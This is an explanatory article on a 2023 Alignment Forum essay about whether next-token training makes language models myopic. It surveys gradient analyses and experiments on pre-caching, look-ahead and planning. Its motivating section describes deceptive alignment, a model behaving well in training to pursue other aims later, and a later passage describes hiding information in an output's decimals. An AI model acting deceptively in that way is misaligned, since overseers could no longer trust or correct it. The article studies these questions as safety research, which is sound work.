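# "How LLMs are and are not myopic": does next-token training make language models short-sighted?

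## The post and its three meanings of "myopic"

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* is a short essay about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It appeared on 25 July 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and on its larger sister site, LessWrong. In AI safety, a "myopic" system is roughly one that gives no weight to anything beyond its immediate task. Language models learn by guessing the next word of a text, which sounds short-sighted, but people had disagreed about whether it makes the models myopic. According to the essay, "myopic" covers three different properties, and ordinary language-model training favours only one of them.

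The post does not name its human author. It was published from the account of janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had earlier written *Simulators*, a long essay on how to think about models like GPT-3. (*Janus' Simulators*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates that essay to September 2022, just before ChatGPT.) But the acknowledgements of the 2023 post thank janus, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and Robert Kralisch for reviewing it, which suggests that janus is not the author. A closing note says that the ideas are a human's, but that GPT-4 wrote most of the text, with human prompting and selection, through Loom, an interface that generates a tree of alternative continuations. The human vouches for the result as technically correct. The post also says that some of the experiments took place at Conjecture, an AI safety company.

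In a footnote to *Simulators*, janus mentioned a possible future post on this subject, which suggests that janus wrote this one, but the acknowledgements suggest otherwise. Early readers assumed janus was the author. One commenter, who returned to the page after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, remarked that the style was very different from all the janus writing they knew, and then reached the closing note.

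### Training on the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a high probability. Nearly all large language models rest on this objective, as *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) notes, with a measure of error called the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T it is

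L = − Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T − 1.

Each term is the penalty at one position in the text. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 1, the penalty is zero; at a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training pushes down the total over the whole text, and the formula allows a slightly higher penalty at one position in exchange for a lower one elsewhere.

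Most language models are transformers, which run the same stack of layers at every position. At each position, each layer produces a hidden state, a vector of numbers that later layers build on. Through attention, a layer can also read the hidden states that the layer below computed at other positions. The causal mask restricts this to the current and earlier positions, so the hidden state h(t, l) at position t and layer l depends only on h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1). Without the mask, training the model to predict the next token would be pointless, because the position that has to predict "Paris" could copy it from the next position.

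With the mask in place, a single pass over a text of 1,000 tokens yields 999 predictions. As janus puts it in a footnote to *Simulators*, every token in the middle of the text is both the answer to one prediction and part of the question for the next. The model also uses a fixed amount of processing for each token, so an obvious "the" gets as much computation as the answer to a hard sum. Human speakers don't work this way, and *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) starts from that contrast.

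During training, the model reads the true text regardless of what it predicted, a procedure engineers call teacher forcing. Suppose the text runs "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the model, having read as far as "in", gives "France" the highest probability. It incurs a penalty but still reads "Paris" at the next position. The model's outputs become its inputs only when the finished model is used to write text. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* stresses that next-token prediction supplies only probabilities. A separate decoding algorithm therefore has to pick a token, append it to the text and run the model again.

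### Three meanings, three verdicts

Safety researchers had hoped for myopic AI because they worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. A system indifferent to the future has no reason to do this, because it would be giving something up now for a later gain. In *Steering Behaviour* (2022), Evan R. Murphy and a co-author described non-myopia as a likely precondition of deceptive alignment, and therefore as something to test for. Whether a language model's myopia protects against deceptive alignment depends on which kind of myopia it has.

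Cognitive myopia means not thinking about the future at all. The post argues that pretraining does not encourage it. For example, if the training text is the record of a chess game, the next token may be White's move. Good players choose moves by working out the opponent's possible replies several moves deep, so a model must do something similar to predict the recorded move well. Looking ahead therefore improves the model's prediction of the very next token. The causal mask hides the rest of the record, but the model can still infer what it may contain. On this account, a cognitively myopic model would perform poorly, because many tasks require some anticipation.

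The chess model could still be prediction-myopic. A model with prediction myopia, which the post also calls value myopia, optimizes only for the accuracy of its immediate next prediction. It may look twenty moves ahead, but only to get the present move right. The post argues that pretraining doesn't produce this kind of myopia either, because later positions read earlier hidden states through attention, so training shapes the earlier computation to be useful to them as well. If Black's next move is a forced recapture, predicting it takes little work, and the model can use the spare computation to prepare for the moves after it. The post expects a trained model to balance the present token efficiently against the rest of the sequence, and to work on a hard problem "in the back of its head" while it predicts the easy tokens that come first. The post infers this from how training works. How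 much models do this has to be measured, and the post's own experiments were informal and reported no numbers.

The post does ascribe consequence-blindness to pretraining. A consequence-blind model chooses its output without regard to any effect the output has. A chess model without this property might overstate the probability of a queen exchange, because games with fewer pieces are easier to predict. Pretraining on human text doesn't reward this, because the recorded games are already over and the model's prediction can't change the moves that follow. The best output at each position is therefore the one that matches how likely each move was.

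The post limits this verdict to text that humans wrote. When the training data includes text that language models produced or influenced, the data may no longer be independent of the model's behaviour, and the post leaves open what follows from that, in theory or in practice. The post also limits all three verdicts to what training rewards. A training goal that is short-sighted in some respect can still produce a model that is not, since nothing guarantees that the model's internal workings match the goal.

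### The views before the post

The simplest view in the debate was that next-token training makes a model purely myopic. On this view, everything a model computes at a token position serves only to predict the next token, and later positions handle later tokens. Murphy and a co-author held a view close to this. They wrote that next-token training is compatible with myopia and gives no obvious incentive for anything else, since the model can pick the most likely next token from the context. They expected non-myopia to arise when developers later fine-tune a model on ratings of whole answers.

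The main text of *Simulators* takes a similar view. In it, janus argued that training for predictive accuracy scores each output directly, regardless of what the output leads to. janus called such incentives "ideally myopic" because they give the model reason to account for the future only when this serves the present prediction. A footnote adds that this is not strictly true, because training also optimises GPT's computation for use by later tokens through attention.

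In the comments on *Steering Behaviour*, the pseudonymous writer gwern objected that a model could not produce decent English if it ignored later tokens. For example, after "The animal in the cage is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends entirely on the noun that follows. When the prompt described an orange predator from India, GPT-3 favoured "a", as in "a tiger". When it described an orange ape from Indonesia, GPT-3 split about 55 to 45 between the two articles and continued with "orangutan" either way. Gwern attributed the split to uncertainty among writers over "a orangutan". Murphy agreed that the model was inferring later words but denied that this mattered for safety, because the inference still helped reduce the loss on the immediate token. Murphy saw no evidence that the model would do worse on "an" in order to do better on "orangutan".

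In the later vocabulary, gwern had shown that GPT-3 is not cognitively myopic, and Murphy had replied that it might still be prediction-myopic. Both points stand, but the example can't settle anything further, because looking ahead to the noun helps the model predict the article itself. Murphy also defined a language model as non-myopic if it can accept a higher loss on the next token to lower the total over several tokens. A model might do that by diverting computation to later predictions, or by choosing a token for the sake of the text it leads to. The definition doesn't distinguish between these, though they have very different implications for safety.

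One commenter under the 2023 post described the second possibility as the notion of non-myopia that comes up most often. On this view, because training minimises prediction errors, the model will learn to output tokens that make later text more predictable, even when they are not the most likely ones. The commenter did not believe this. Murphy and the co-author did not expect to find such behaviour in GPT-3 either, but they sketched a test for it. In their example, the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data, 9,999 times in ordinary sentences and once before a strange string of symbols that is followed by a long run of the letter "a". A model that steers towards easy text would follow "this" with the strange string, because the run of "a"s after it is trivial to predict.

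Training would discourage this because it raises the loss. Counting only the loss from predicting whether the strange string comes next, a model that gives the string its true frequency, one in 10,000, has an average loss of about 0.001, while a model that gives it a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Easier predictions later don't make up for the difference, because in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the text continues in ordinary English whatever the model predicts. The model's prediction could bring about the easy run of letters only if the model were writing the text itself, which it never does under teacher forcing.

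Janus had made this argument before the 2023 post, in reply to a question from the researcher Adam Jermyn under *Simulators*. Jermyn had asked about a model giving up some accuracy on the current token to make the next one easier to predict. Janus answered that it depends on what that means. A transformer does have an incentive to do internal computation that helps its later predictions, even though this may make its current prediction less accurate. But it has no incentive to choose a prediction for the effect that token would have on the text that follows, because during training its predictions don't affect the text it must predict. Janus added that, for the same reason, training doesn't directly correct faults that build up over many steps of GPT's own writing, such as getting stuck in a loop.

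The thread also contains a simple way to sort such cases, which is to ask which of the things that training can adjust affect the loss, and by what route. In GPT, hidden states affect the loss on later predictions in the same text, while the output affects only the loss on the prediction it expresses. Janus cautioned that incentives are not constraints, and that a trained model might come to care about the effects of its words anyway, though janus knew of no convincing argument that it would.

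The core of the 2023 post had already appeared in a footnote and a comment thread. The post gave the distinction names, separated cognitive myopia from the other meanings, and added the complication of training on model-written text, but it did not end the argument over the word. In the comments on *Simulators*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that the pretraining objective is not myopic, because parameter updates run back from later positions across the entire context. Habryka conceded that it was less myopic than he had implied but still thought, without much confidence, that it was fair to call it myopic "in the relevant way". Turner is right about prediction myopia, and Habryka can also be right if "the relevant way" means consequence-blindness.

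## Why training shapes computation for later tokens

Turner's objection was about how parameter updates reach the model's computations, and the post from janus's account relies on the same mechanism. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the model has to predict "Paris" at "in", where it reads the hidden states at "Eiffel" and "Tower" through attention. A poor prediction of "Paris" may therefore come from what the model computed at "Tower", and training corrects that computation too. It does this using the gradient, which specifies how to change each parameter to lower the loss. The gradient flows backwards along every path that carried information forwards. The model also has to predict "is" at "Tower", so the hidden states there receive gradients from both predictions.

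### The gradient as a double sum

Wu, Morris and Levine separate these signals in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* A transformer uses the same parameters θ at every position, but suppose for a moment that each position i had its own copy, θᵢ. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. Because of the causal mask, ℓⱼ depends only on the copies at positions 1 to j. In the real model all the copies are equal, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the copies:

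∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, summed over every position i and every j ≥ i.

Here ∇ᵢℓⱼ is the signal from the loss at position j to the computation at position i. A text with three predictions gives six terms. Three of them, ∇₁ℓ₁, ∇₂ℓ₂ and ∇₃ℓ₃, push each position to improve its own prediction. In the other three, ∇₁ℓ₂, ∇₁ℓ₃ and ∇₂ℓ₃, j is greater than i, and only these terms push earlier positions to compute what later positions can use. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 999 terms concern a position's own prediction and 498,501 concern a later one. These counts are a poor guide to the terms' strength, because the model may barely attend to a hidden state from 500 tokens back, and then the corresponding term is close to zero.

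Each term with j greater than i is a sum over routes, because one position can influence another through the positions in between. What the model computed at "Eiffel" can reach "in" directly or by way of "Tower". Janus returned to these routes in a 2025 post arguing against the claim that language models cannot, even in principle, access their earlier internal states. The blogger vgel summarises the post in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. Janus describes two information highways, one going up through the layers at each position and one going across positions at each layer. Information moving up n layers and across m positions can take the steps in any order, which gives C(m+n, n) routes. There are 3 routes for one layer and two positions, and 286 for three layers and ten positions.

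In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) put that explanation into a prompt and tested a 32-billion-parameter model. They added a vector for a concept such as "cats" to the model's hidden states during the first part of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 39.9% with the injection and 0.8% without it. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come through the earlier hidden states.

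Later positions use earlier hidden states, but this alone does not show why training produced those states. Wu, Morris and Levine consider two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even though it does not help the present prediction. The terms with j greater than i encourage this. The other explanation, breadcrumbs, is that the features computed for the present prediction also happen to be useful later.

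In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) propose another possibility, which they call circuit sharing. Suppose a feature helps with the prediction at position 40. Training adjusts the parameters to compute it there, and because position 7 uses the same parameters, the feature may also appear at position 7, where it helps no prediction. So a feature that is useless for the current prediction doesn't prove pre-caching. For each hidden state, they split the gradient into a direct part, which passes through that state to the prediction at its own position, a pre-cached part, which passes through it to later predictions, and a shared part, which bypasses it.

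Researchers can isolate pre-caching through myopic training, which deletes the terms with j greater than i. They do this with a stop-gradient, which lets a value pass forward but blocks the training signal from passing back through it. Later positions still use earlier hidden states, and in the version that Wu, Morris and Levine use, training still adjusts how they do so. But the later losses no longer shape what the earlier positions compute. Wu, Morris and Levine prove that, under certain conditions, myopic training converges to parameters that are best for the present predictions, taking the past computation as given. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a single smooth bowl. A real network's loss isn't, so the theorem can guide expectations about language models but doesn't guarantee this result for them.

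### What limited capacity does

These terms can make a model less accurate on the present token. For example, suppose a position has one unit of capacity and uses u of it for its own prediction and 1 − u to prepare for a later one. The loss is (1 − u)² on its own prediction and u² on the later one.

Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses, (1 − u)² + u². The slope of the sum, −2(1 − u) + 2u, is zero at u = 1/2, where each prediction has a loss of 1/4. With a stop-gradient, only (1 − u)² trains the position, so u settles at 1. The loss is then 0 on the position's own prediction and 1 on the later one, for a total of 1, compared with 1/2 under ordinary training.

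That increase of 1/2 is the myopia gap, which is how much higher the loss of a myopically trained model is than that of an ordinary one. Wu, Morris and Levine divide the gap into a bonus, the improvement in the present prediction, and a malus, the harm to later ones. Here the bonus is 1/4 and the malus is 3/4. The two can also cancel. If the losses were 1 − u and u, the total would be 1 however the position divided its capacity, so the gap would be zero even if the ordinary model used all of that capacity for the later prediction. A model with a small gap could therefore do about as well without pre-caching, but it may still pre-cache.

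If each prediction has its own unit of capacity, ordinary training uses both units fully and brings both losses to zero, so the model no longer sacrifices one prediction for the other. But if the second unit sits at the earlier position, that position still does computation that only the later prediction needs. Only the later loss can train that unit to do this, so a stop-gradient would leave it untrained.

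janus's 2023 post says that a model "can and will" sacrifice next-token accuracy for accuracy further ahead. In the comments, the AI researcher David Krueger asked whether this would happen even with infinite capacity and, if so, for a simple example. Caspar Oesterheld, another researcher, replied that it wouldn't, and that janus probably wasn't claiming it would. On Oesterheld's reading, training optimises some intermediate computations for both the next token and, say, the twentieth, and limited capacity forces a trade-off between them. The example above fits this reading, because its trade-off came entirely from having a single unit.

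Real models have limited capacity, and an experiment suggests that the two jobs interfere with each other. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) start from the same double sum. They call the terms for a position's own prediction "prediction" and the terms for later predictions "state". They built a transformer that separates the two by inserting an extra, learned token after every token of the text. The model makes its prediction at the extra token, while the hidden states at the ordinary tokens carry information forward. Later positions can read the extra tokens' hidden states only within a short window, which was 64 positions in most of the experiments.

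Separating the two jobs lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390. Part of that gain comes from the extra step of computation. A control model with the same extra step but no separation reached 2.410, so the separation itself accounts for 0.02 of the drop. This margin was about the same at every size and did not shrink as the model grew thirty times larger. This is evidence that the two jobs conflict in models of this size, but it doesn't quite test Oesterheld's answer, which was about what limited capacity forces on a model. Training might also let the two jobs interfere in a model with room for both, and the experiment can't distinguish these causes.

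### A shared encoder and two output heads

Oesterheld also proposed a toy model that leaves out attention and keeps only the question of which loss trains which part of the network. The data are triples (x, z₁, z₂). The model has to predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. It has three parts:

- an encoder f, which turns x into an internal representation y = f(x);
- an output head g₁, which predicts z₁ from y;
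- an output head g₂, which predicts z₂ from y and z₁.

Two separate models could make these predictions, but both predictions presumably require interpreting x, and sharing f avoids doing that twice. During training, g₂ receives the true z₁ rather than g₁'s prediction, as in teacher forcing.

The loss on z₁ trains f and g₁, and the loss on z₂ trains f and g₂. Because both losses train f, f will sometimes trade accuracy on one prediction for accuracy on the other if f is small or y can hold little information. When z₁ is easy, f will use most of its computation for z₂. Only the loss on z₁ trains g₁, so training pushes g₁ towards prediction myopia. This doesn't push g₁ towards cognitive myopia, because g₁ will learn to work out z₂ first if predicting z₁ well requires it.

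Most of a transformer's hidden states are like y, since later positions can read them. The last layer's output is like the output of g₁. Each layer reads other positions' states only from the layer below, so no later position reads the last layer's output, and no gradient from a later loss reaches it.

Oesterheld's Fibonacci example shows what this rules out. In the Fibonacci sequence, every number is the sum of the two before it, as in 21, 34, 55, 89. Let x be a position in the sequence, z₁ the number at that position and z₂ the number after it. Suppose g₁ is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers and g₂ isn't. For x = 10, the right outputs are 55 and 89. But g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, which is only slightly wrong and has the previous number, 34, hidden in the decimals. Then g₂ would only have to read off the 34 and add it to 55.

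Training removes this code for two reasons. First, g₂ never receives it, because its input during training is the true value, 55, without the hidden digits. Second, even if g₂ did read the output of g₁, the loss on z₂ would not train g₁. The only loss that trains g₁ counts the hidden digits as an error, so g₁ would learn to drop them. The loss on z₂ does train f, however, so f can learn to compute 34 and place it in y. Training can therefore add information useful for a later prediction to the shared representation, but not to the first output.

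For f, this depends on teacher forcing. Oesterheld points out that if g₂ read g₁'s guess during training, the loss on z₂ would train f to steer g₁ toward guesses that help predict z₂, unless a stop-gradient blocked the gradient through g₁'s guess.

### How far early predictions can shift

The gradient from later losses reaches early hidden states, which the model also uses to predict early tokens, so it could change those predictions. Beth Barnes discussed this in the post *simulator framing and confusions about llms* and guessed that the effect would not be large.

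A commenter called porby argued that GPT-like models look ahead only to predict the current token better. Every prediction has its own loss, and a change to the parameters affects a great many predictions, so the change has to help across all of them. An early prediction can seldom change much to help a later one without getting worse itself. Porby also repeated janus's point that a model gains nothing in training by favouring tokens that lead to easier text.

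Another commenter replied that this went too far, since a model can lower its total loss by making a half-hearted effort at the current token and using the rest of its computation to prepare for later ones. The commenter's example was the induction head, a mechanism that researchers have found in transformers and that completes repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalska" and later says "Marta" again, an induction head predicts "Kowalska". This takes two layers of attention:

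1. At "Kowalska", a previous-token head in the earlier layer records that the token before it was "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head in the later layer looks for a position with that record, finds "Kowalska" and copies it.

The record is of little use for predicting the word after "Kowalska". It mostly exists so that a later position can find it.

Porby accepted the correction, adding that the output should still be unbiased on average. The two points are compatible, because a prediction can become less accurate without favouring tokens that make later ones easier to predict. A chess model that uses little computation on the present move might give two moves a probability of 0.5 each, when a deeper analysis would have given one of them 0.9. Its prediction is vaguer, but it isn't biased towards the move that makes the rest of the game easier to predict. Likewise, in the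 capacity example, u determines how good the present prediction is but not which token it favours.

In the induction-head example, knowing the previous token can also help with the present prediction. If it helps enough, breadcrumbs would explain the record of that token just as well as pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues built a task that excludes this possibility. The first half of each sequence consists of random tokens, and the second half draws on whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first half. To solve the task, a two-layer model has to mark each position in the first half that comes right after an "A". The mark can't help with the prediction there, because the next token is random. Models with myopic training failed to learn the task, and Rofin and colleagues conclude that this two-layer circuit cannot develop without pre-caching. In ordinary text, the previous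 token often does help predict the next one, so myopic training might still produce the first half of an induction head as a by-product.

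## How much models compute for later tokens

The gradient lets training shape early hidden states to improve later predictions, but only experiments can show how much this happens. They can test whether later predictions use what the model computed earlier. They can also test whether training produced that computation because it helps later predictions (pre-caching) or whether the help is incidental (breadcrumbs), and whether pre-caching makes the model less accurate on the current token.

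### Fact recall and the Conjecture runs

The 2023 post from janus's account relies mainly on a result about how models recall facts, known as ROME after the editing method in the same paper. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the model's input at the words "Space Needle". Over 1,000 such facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original hidden state only at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points.

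The model looks up facts about the Space Needle while it processes the name, and later positions use them. The post takes this as confirmation of pre-caching. It argues that the next token after "The Eiffel Tower" is almost certainly "is", so looking up the tower's location would be useless if only the next token mattered.

But facts about a subject often help predict the next token. After a person's name, for example, the choice between "is" and "was" can depend on whether the person is still alive. Training could build a general lookup for such cases, and that lookup might also retrieve a tower's location. Breadcrumbs could therefore explain the result too, because the experiment shows where the recall happens but not which losses produced it.

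The post's other evidence is more direct, because it comes from changing the training. Researchers at Conjecture trained four ordinary transformers and four myopic ones, which had stop-gradients between positions, at sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used the same data for all the models and tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. Myopic training reduced performance very little at 117 million parameters and more at larger sizes. The post gives no figures and includes a warning not to treat these informal runs as strong evidence.

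### Removing the later losses

Wu, Morris and Levine published the first quantitative test in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* They began with an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and the result of a biased coin flip. Usually it only has to return x, but if the flip is heads, it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions.

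To sum sin(10x) over ten positions efficiently, a two-layer transformer can compute the sine at every position in its first layer and add ten of the results in its second. Each sine doesn't help with the prediction at its own position, so only the losses at later positions can train the model to compute it there. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines in advance, the second layer has to compute all ten at once.

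The ordinary models learned the task, but the myopic ones failed. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, and the myopic models between 0.97 and 1.26. The ordinary model did well even when the coin came up heads only 1% of the time. In that version, training still taught the model to compute the sine every time, even though there was a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions would need it.

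Ordinary text may not reward preparation so strongly. To find out, Wu, Morris and Levine trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million short passages of 64 tokens each. They compared four versions:

| Model | What it reads from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own hidden states | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own hidden states, without training from later losses | 3.40 |
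| Locally myopic | The hidden states of the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopic model's loss is 3.40 and the ordinary model's is 3.28, so the myopia gap is 0.12. Access to the past lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit. Most of what later positions gain from earlier ones therefore doesn't require pre-caching. Wu, Morris and Levine conclude that breadcrumbs are the better explanation for models of this size.

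Still, 0.12 is not negligible. It means the myopic model gives the right token a probability about 11% lower on average (geometric mean). For a rough comparison, the ordinary transformers that Monea and colleagues trained on other data improved by 0.11 when scaled from 379 million to 831 million parameters.

The locally myopic model provides a measure of how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model gives up. It reads hidden states the ordinary model has already computed, and no later position reads its own, so it can use all its computation to predict the next token. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. This fits the post's claim that a model "can and will" sacrifice next-token accuracy, but the effect is very small at this model size.

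The trade-off is also visible across positions in a text. On passages from books, the myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the first few positions, where there is little earlier text to use, and worse after that.

Wu, Morris and Levine tested whether the gap depends on model size, using the openly available Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size, which agrees with the Conjecture runs. The trend is plausible, but its steepness is uncertain because they didn't train these models from scratch. They took models that had already been trained ordinarily and trained each one further on 10 million short sequences, either ordinarily or myopically. The myopic versions may have kept some pre-cached features from their earlier training, which would make the measured gap too small. Or the change of method may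 have disrupted features that a model trained myopically from the start would have replaced with something else, which would make the gap too large.

Wu, Morris and Levine also measured the two parts of the gradient in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at different stages of its original training. The part from each position's own loss was consistently larger than the part from later losses, even though later losses contribute far more terms to the double sum.

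### A much larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues found a larger effect in tiny language models they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, a gap of 0.76, which is about six times the gap for GPT-2. They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching.

Neither paper explains the difference. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, since these models had only four layers and the gaps in the other experiments were smaller for smaller models. The stories are a different kind of text, and training lasted only 1,000 steps, which may have been too few for the myopic models to catch up.

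A more likely cause is where each team blocked the gradient. When one position attends to another, it reads a key and a value, both computed from the other position's hidden state. The key determines how much attention that position gets, and the value carries the information. Wu, Morris and Levine put the stop-gradient before computing the keys and values, so later losses still trained the weights that produce them. Rofin and colleagues put it afterward, so those weights in their myopic models learned only from each position's attention to itself. The models therefore got little training in passing on even the information they already had. If this is the reason, 0.76 overstates the value of pre-caching, and 0.12 is the better estimate.

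Rofin and colleagues also examined which features depend on pre-caching. They trained probes, small models that predict a given feature from the hidden states. The probes predicted parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones. The exception was a token's position in the story, which the ordinary models learned to represent largely through gradients from later losses.

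They then used their split of the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model keeps track of some squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The direct part had no clear effect on how well it represented these squares. The pre-cached part helped (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 3.05 on their measure of influence), and the shared part probably helped more (2.93 to 9.91). So a model may represent information it doesn't need yet mainly because it uses the same parameters at positions where it does need that information.

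Retraining a large model to trace its gradients would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an indirect measure for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They removed one feature at a time from a hidden state and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. A high ratio suggests that the feature was pre-cached. The features with the highest ratios mostly related to computer code.

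Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single hidden state. If pre-caching caused this look-ahead, the maps should rely most on the features with high ratios, but they relied more on features that mainly affect the next token. The researchers call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

Gemma 2 could still do a lot of pre-caching despite this result, because a model can prepare for a later prediction without predicting the later token itself. For example, an induction head's record that "Kowalska" followed "Marta" helps only if "Marta" comes up again, and it contains no information about what the next five words will be.

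### Solving equations over a row of dots

The post also claims that a model works on a hard problem "in the back of its head" before reaching it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested an extreme case. It gave large open models a question, followed by meaningless tokens such as dots, and then asked for the answer with no written reasoning.

On small systems of equations, adding dots after the question raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Putting the dots before the question didn't help on any of the tasks, which suggests that the models use the extra positions to work on a question they have already read.

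Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on what the model had computed at the dots. They took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different numbers and copied the keys and values at the dots from one problem into the other. This changed DeepSeek V3's answer in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% the model gave the answer to the problem they had copied from. Most of the changed answers were simply wrong, but the correct answer to the problem they had copied from also rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, so the dots carried information about that particular problem.

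This is good evidence that models can do useful computation at positions where the visible token is trivial, but it doesn't establish that they learned to do so from the losses on later tokens. Without dots, DeepSeek V3 goes through the intermediate values layer by layer at the answer position. With dots, the same values appear in the same layer order, spread across the row of dots. This is what we would expect if the parameters that solve equations at the answer position also run at the dots, which would be circuit sharing. DeepSeek V3 is also an imperfect test of next-token training, because its developers added losses for predicting tokens further ahead, one of the methods Monea and colleagues survey.

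A small experiment by Wu, Morris and Levine comes closer to identifying the cause. They trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padding each number with zeros to either five or ten digits. The zeros are trivial to predict, so myopic training does not reward any other computation at those positions. With longer padding, the ordinary model improved, reaching 99% accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers, while the myopic model's accuracy on the same pairs fell from 39% to 5%. The researchers suggest that the myopic model gained no useful computation from the zeros and had more trouble finding the relevant digits in a longer input. In this case, the ability to use filler does seem to depend on gradients from later losses. But these models were trained on padded problems, whereas the ordinary text used to train large models rarely contains rows of dots before an answer.

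### Planning "accountant" before writing "an"

Cognitive myopia is a separate matter, because a model can learn to look ahead to get the present token right without any gradient from later losses. Gwern's test of GPT-3 with "a tiger" and "a orangutan" suggested that models do look ahead, but it covered only their outputs. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied the internals of Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models.

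One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to pick the noun before it can choose the article. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

Inside the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely where it had been wrong. The effect was much weaker when they froze the model's other features, so the model uses the planned noun to work out the article, and the link doesn't come simply from "accountant" and "an" having similar representations.

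Under Hanna and Ameisen's strict standard, a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word later and also shapes the words that lead up to it. A model that represents "Austin" while processing "The capital of Texas" therefore isn't planning when it writes "is", because it would write "is" anyway. The same reasoning applies to the Eiffel Tower example in the post.

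Longer plans were rare. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", chose "rabbit" in advance and wrote a second line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3 by altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line. In the larger models, this often changed the final word to fit the new rhyme, but the words before it didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones had. The models mostly found a rhyme only near the end of the line.

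*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that stored information is easy to mistake for a plan, because a probe can read information from a hidden state that may play no part in what the model writes. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read a couplet's coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models still attended to the last word of the first line.

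Planning was more common in larger models in the Qwen-3 experiments, so its rarity at 14 billion parameters is little evidence that it is rare in the much larger models now in use.

### When teacher forcing gives the plan away

Bachmann and Nagarajan call next-token training myopic for a different reason. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), they argue that it can fail to teach planning even when good prediction requires it. This failure results from teacher forcing in tasks where one step is hard and the rest are easy. *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (Nagarajan et al., 2025) develops the criticism further.

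A maze might have ten long corridors leading from the entrance, only one of which reaches the exit. The training text describes the maze and then gives the correct route. To predict the first step, the model has to trace the route back from the exit. To predict the second, it only has to continue along the right corridor, because teacher forcing has already supplied the correct first step. The model quickly learns to follow a corridor. After that, the later steps have almost no loss left, so they provide no signal for learning to plan. Only the first step does, and a single right answer may be too little to teach a long calculation. The model may end up predicting all the later steps perfectly but guessing the first, with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

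This doesn't contradict the post, which is about what the loss rewards. In the maze, the loss rewards planning, since a model that traced the route would predict the first step better. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training finds that solution. When it doesn't, the model is cognitively myopic on this task despite having an incentive to think ahead.

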